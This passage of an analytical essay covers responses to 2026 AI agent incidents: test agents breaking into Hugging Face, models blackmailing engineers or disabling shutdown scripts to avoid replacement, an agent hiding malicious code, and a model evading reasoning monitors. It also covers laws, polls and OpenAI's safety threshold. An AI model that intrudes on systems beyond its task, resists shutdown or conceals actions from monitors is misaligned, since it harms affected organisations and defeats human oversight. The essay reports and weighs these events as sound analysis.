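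Constantin also thought that agents lacked goals that survive new discoveries, and it is still unclear whether they have them. An agent that finishes a week-long task has kept its goal through many surprises, but someone else supplied the goal and the task had an end. The shopkeeping agents that reporters talked out of their profits and the email assistant that lost its main instruction are evidence for her view. When she revised her views in 2024, she thought that an AI would need something like awareness of its own existence before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models given information that they were about to be replaced sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and models may do this because their training data includes stories in which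 AIs do. But a model that protects itself for that reason is still protecting itself, so the experiments count at least slightly against her claim that such awareness must come first.

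## How people and governments responded to the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their own models had intruded on other organisations during tests. The damage seems to have been limited, so these incidents were warning shots, close to the contained disaster that a LessWrong commenter had hoped for in 2023.

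Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it, as KQED reported, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. The commenter had expected OpenAI to cut the agent off. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic then checked its old tests and found intrusions going back to April, which had caused no alarm at the time because nobody had noticed them.

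### Lost control or poor security

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the agents' attack on Hugging Face a turning point and wrote that it was the first cyberattack an AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it a "warning shot" and urged the government to act before a preventable disaster. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which the Center for AI Safety took as a sign that models trained to pursue goals with determination may do harmful things along the way.

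Some people had predicted behaviour of this kind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that companies grow AI systems by training them and don't know what motives the training gives them. Palisade Research, which Jeffrey Ladish directs, had reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model sometimes disabled a script that was about to switch it off, apparently to finish some maths problems. On this view, the attack was an early and fairly harmless example of what better models will do more competently.

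Other people saw the incident as a company's failure to secure its own tests. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objected that calling agents "rogue" treats software as human and hides the important issues. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argued that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. He also argued that journalists had then repeated the industry's advertising, and quoted an OpenAI manager who had told a hacking conference that the incident was a "watershed moment for computer security".

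The sceptics make a persuasive case against the language people used to describe the agents. Higgins collected descriptions of the agents as founding "civilizations", and a post in which the congressman Ted Lieu said they had selected a leader and had kamikaze agents. The agents did leave each other messages, but a message in which an agent takes command doesn't prove they had anything like a human chain of command, just as text under AutoGPT's "thoughts" heading didn't prove it had a mind.

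Higgins is less reliable on the facts. He wrote that the agents had coordinated as instructed, but METR, which investigated the incident without payment from OpenAI, found that they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and about 700 worked together on the attack. Advertising doesn't explain everything OpenAI did, either. Techdirt reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki in the spring, and that the company seems to have known for months without telling the public, although a company that wanted to boast about its agents could have announced it.

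He was right that METR's report had limits. It dealt mostly with a single week in July and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the company's own investigation. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but his argument depends on how badly OpenAI had guarded them, and the report is much weaker evidence of that.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

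One way to compare the explanations is to change the model and keep the security the same. If poor security was the whole cause, any model capable of the attack should behave roughly the same way given the same opportunity, but if the models' dispositions matter, some will take the opportunity and others won't.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test like this. OpenAI added decoy targets to the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident, to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra, a newer and more capable model, never did. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. This is fairly strong evidence that models' dispositions matter.

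It is weaker evidence that Astra is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later warned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The same problem could affect the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that had been told to develop exploits and thought everything around it was part of an exercise might have treated the decoys as acceptable targets.

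Anthropic found something similar in its own cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This is different from wanting to escape, but the distinction may not matter to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

The reverse test is to keep the same model and change the security. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This shows that the company had protections it wasn't using in the test, but it is little evidence about the models, because such safeguards work equally well whether or not a model intends harm.

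Concealment would be more informative, because poor security gives an agent an opportunity but doesn't explain why it would hide what it did. Anthropic found no sign that agents tried to conceal their actions in the four incidents it assessed. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case that is the hardest to explain by poor security. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

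More time would also help. Poor security will look like the main cause if intrusions stop after companies tighten their tests, but not if they continue under good security as models improve.

Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI could have guarded its agents badly and the agents could also have done something nobody asked for. The dispute mattered because the remedies differ. Inspections and fines might be enough for a company with bad security. But if better models are also harder to control, better security only delays the problem, and there is a case for slowing AI development.

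### The panic came seven weeks later

At first many people carried on much as before. In late July, Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. (Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Around then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington, where reporters asked him whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings. He replied "not really", according to *AI #179 Part 2*, an instalment of Zvi's newsletter subtitled "Hearing The Fire Alarm".

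People inside the companies reacted more strongly. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon do the whole job of building its successors, too quickly for people to oversee. Because they thought a company or country that slowed down alone might be overtaken, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown, which would need some way to check that everyone complied. Altman called the letter "very important". When a reporter asked about deceleration, he said he wouldn't use that word but had talked about the need to "pace" AI.

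The public panic came in September. Early that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to continue rising rapidly, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Then Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post had drawn over 110 million views by 9 September, and a public response from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, made it much more explosive.

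One person can account for several views, and many of those who saw the post may have disagreed with it. Coxon also wrote it after METR had published its findings and OpenAI had announced that Astra might be dangerous, so nobody knows how much attention he would have received without them. But Axios attributes the panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a figure of 25% a year earlier, so the estimates were not new, and many people seem to have reacted to them because someone had given up a job over the risk.

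Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon hadn't answered the essential question of what people were supposed to do. The April 2022 call for an alarm in effective altruism had failed for the same reason. This time a proposal followed within days. On 12 September Amodei said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that without more time spent on safeguards, swarming agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026), he outlined a plan for companies and governments.

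A month earlier Anthropic had taken a different position on its own work, saying that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two positions are consistent if Amodei wanted everyone to slow down together rather than Anthropic alone. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, noted that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they could share a distrust of Anthropic without agreeing about the danger.

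Six days before that statement, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that they also cited the companies' own leaders, who had said the technology could threaten humanity. This is a good example of what Grace means by an excuse, because the nonprofits could quote the people building AI instead of asking a judge to trust their own opinion of it.

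### New laws and old ones

Within weeks of OpenAI's admission, members of Congress from both parties introduced two bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Lieu named the Hugging Face incident as one of his reasons. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend work on models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

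Zvi supported the first bill but found gaps in it. The maximum fine is around $20 million a day, which a large company could easily pay to avoid switching off its main product. Coverage also depends on a model's past revenue, so a new model would start outside the law, although he thought the first day was the most dangerous. And nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. He was more cautious about the FRONTIER Act, which would permanently override state laws and doesn't require companies to bring the risk of catastrophe below any particular level.

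The FRONTIER Act is largely a national version of laws that California and New York had already passed. It is easy to credit July with more than it caused, because a lot was already under way:

- California's law on advanced AI had been in force since January. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fitted that law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.
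- In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the American government early access to top models. The White House sent companies a draft in the summer, but the order came before the attack.
- On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare (2026) describes this in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.
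- On 18 July people held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states. OpenAI hadn't yet admitted its part in the attack, and the protesters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and water.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is the most instructive of these responses. The government acted weeks before any agent attacked Hugging Face, so officials evidently didn't need a fire alarm to act against a model. The withdrawal was also harsher than anything in the two bills because it took effect at once. After July, members of Congress wanted wider and more permanent powers, but their bills would restrict nobody until they passed.

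### What the polls can and can't show

The Center for AI Safety mentions a survey published in June in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) put the figure at 64%. If each survey put the same question to about 1,000 people, sampling error could hide a real change of about four points in either direction, and the comparison is weaker still if the questions differed. The surveys are not evidence that the summer changed many minds, but they don't rule it out.

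A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Without earlier results for the same question, the poll doesn't show whether this concern was new.

The Pew Research Center has for years asked Americans, in the same words, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% two years later. The rise coincided with ChatGPT's first months and the releases of GPT-4 and AutoGPT, but many other things happened in that period, and the surveys don't show which events mattered. Concern then stayed flat while agents went from five-minute tasks to tasks of a few hours, so public concern doesn't simply follow what AI can do.

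None of these questions is quite right for detecting a fire alarm. Most Americans already thought in June that AI was moving too fast, so an alarm only needed to let them know that the others agreed. Pollsters could measure this by asking people to guess how most Americans would answer. If more people guessed "too fast" after an incident, it would have worked as an alarm even if polls of their own opinions had hardly changed.

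### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI's safety framework is close to the preset alarm that Grace recommended. The alarm went off in August, and the company's own documents let readers compare what it had promised with what it did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The framework says OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards and security standards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

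| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, said that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
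| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI deserves some credit for its response. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reached its conclusion about Astra one night and told the public the next day, though it could have waited until the tests were finished. It also committed substantial computing power to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

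Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt further development". On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had settled what safeguards were good enough, but work that met its new rules continued. The wording also allows a looser reading, in which OpenAI specified its standards by issuing those rules and only had to halt work that fell short of them. A critic had already called the standard for the lower level, High, "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules when it released its first High model in cybersecurity.

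OpenAI didn't follow the order it had expected. On 18 August, eleven days after it said that Astra might be Critical, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Writing rules in a calm period is much less useful if the hardest part is left until the danger arrives.

It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI attributed the pause to both Astra and the Hugging Face attack, but described the two weeks in its September account as following the attack. An embarrassing incident might have led to the same pause without any framework.

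OpenAI also decided for itself which of its models had reached the Critical threshold. According to Platformer, safety experts in late July saw the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as only High. It later said Astra was the first model it was designating as Critical, but Astra had played no part in the attack. Altman said the company had permanently deactivated the unreleased model that did take part. An outsider reading the definition of Critical might well think that an unprompted attack on a real company came close to meeting it.

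One of the safeguards that justified the release was also getting weaker. OpenAI monitors what its models write while they reason, to catch dangerous plans. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could. OpenAI said that Astra was better behaved than earlier models and that other protections were in place, but the monitoring is meant to catch the cases where a model still behaves badly.

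In 2023, Zvi predicted that a developer would find alarming abilities in a model, loosen its standards and release it anyway. That prediction fits Astra much better than it fitted GPT-5, though he was only partly right about the standards. OpenAI released Astra under the old definition of the threshold, which allowed a release with sufficient safeguards, and didn't raise the threshold to avoid crossing it.

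### Acceptable to say, expensive to do

By autumn people could say openly that AI was close to being dangerous without damaging their careers or looking foolish. A thousand employees had said so where their employers could see it, and Amodei had given a date. The change also reached people who had accepted the argument long before. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding Yudkowsky's case convincing in 2022 but not doing much about it, because it didn't feel real.

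This is a stronger response than one would expect from Yudkowsky's essay for an event short of AGI, but it happened more as Grace expected. She thought a respected person's warning would move people more than a technical result. OpenAI's admission in July, the technical result in this case, didn't cause a general panic. The panic came seven weeks later, after warnings from named people with something to lose. Grace also expected opposing camps, and they formed quickly. Three days after OpenAI's admission, more than 50 companies published a letter supporting models that anyone can download. They were mainly responding to a possible ban on Chinese models, but they were also asking for more AI that nobody can switch off.

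People still had not agreed on an explanation by late October, when *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) gave both, that companies had been careless and that agents might work towards their own ends. Yudkowsky had said that people would be able to argue about every sign, and they argued about this one for months, even though investigators had access to the logs of the attack.

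Development hardly slowed. METR's November estimate has agents' time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, even if OpenAI had stopped everything for its two weeks, the delay would have cost it

2^(14/110) − 1 ≈ 9%

of growth in time horizon. It stopped only some of its training, and no other company is known to have agreed to match it. By the end of September OpenAI had added information to Astra's system card about "dots", which are always-on agents that run on the model. So the company had gone from pausing Astra to building permanent agents on it in under two months.

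This fits the prediction of the commenter who answered Grace, that worry would spread faster than joint action that requires sacrifice. Like the merchants in the market game, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" all knew of the danger. They wanted a slowdown, but said that no company could be expected to begin one alone.

Five months is a short time to judge governments, though. The ozone treaty came two years after the discovery of the hole over Antarctica, even though chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. The bills and the lawsuit may still force companies to do what they have so far only said they would like to do together. But if time horizons keep doubling at the present rate, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years.
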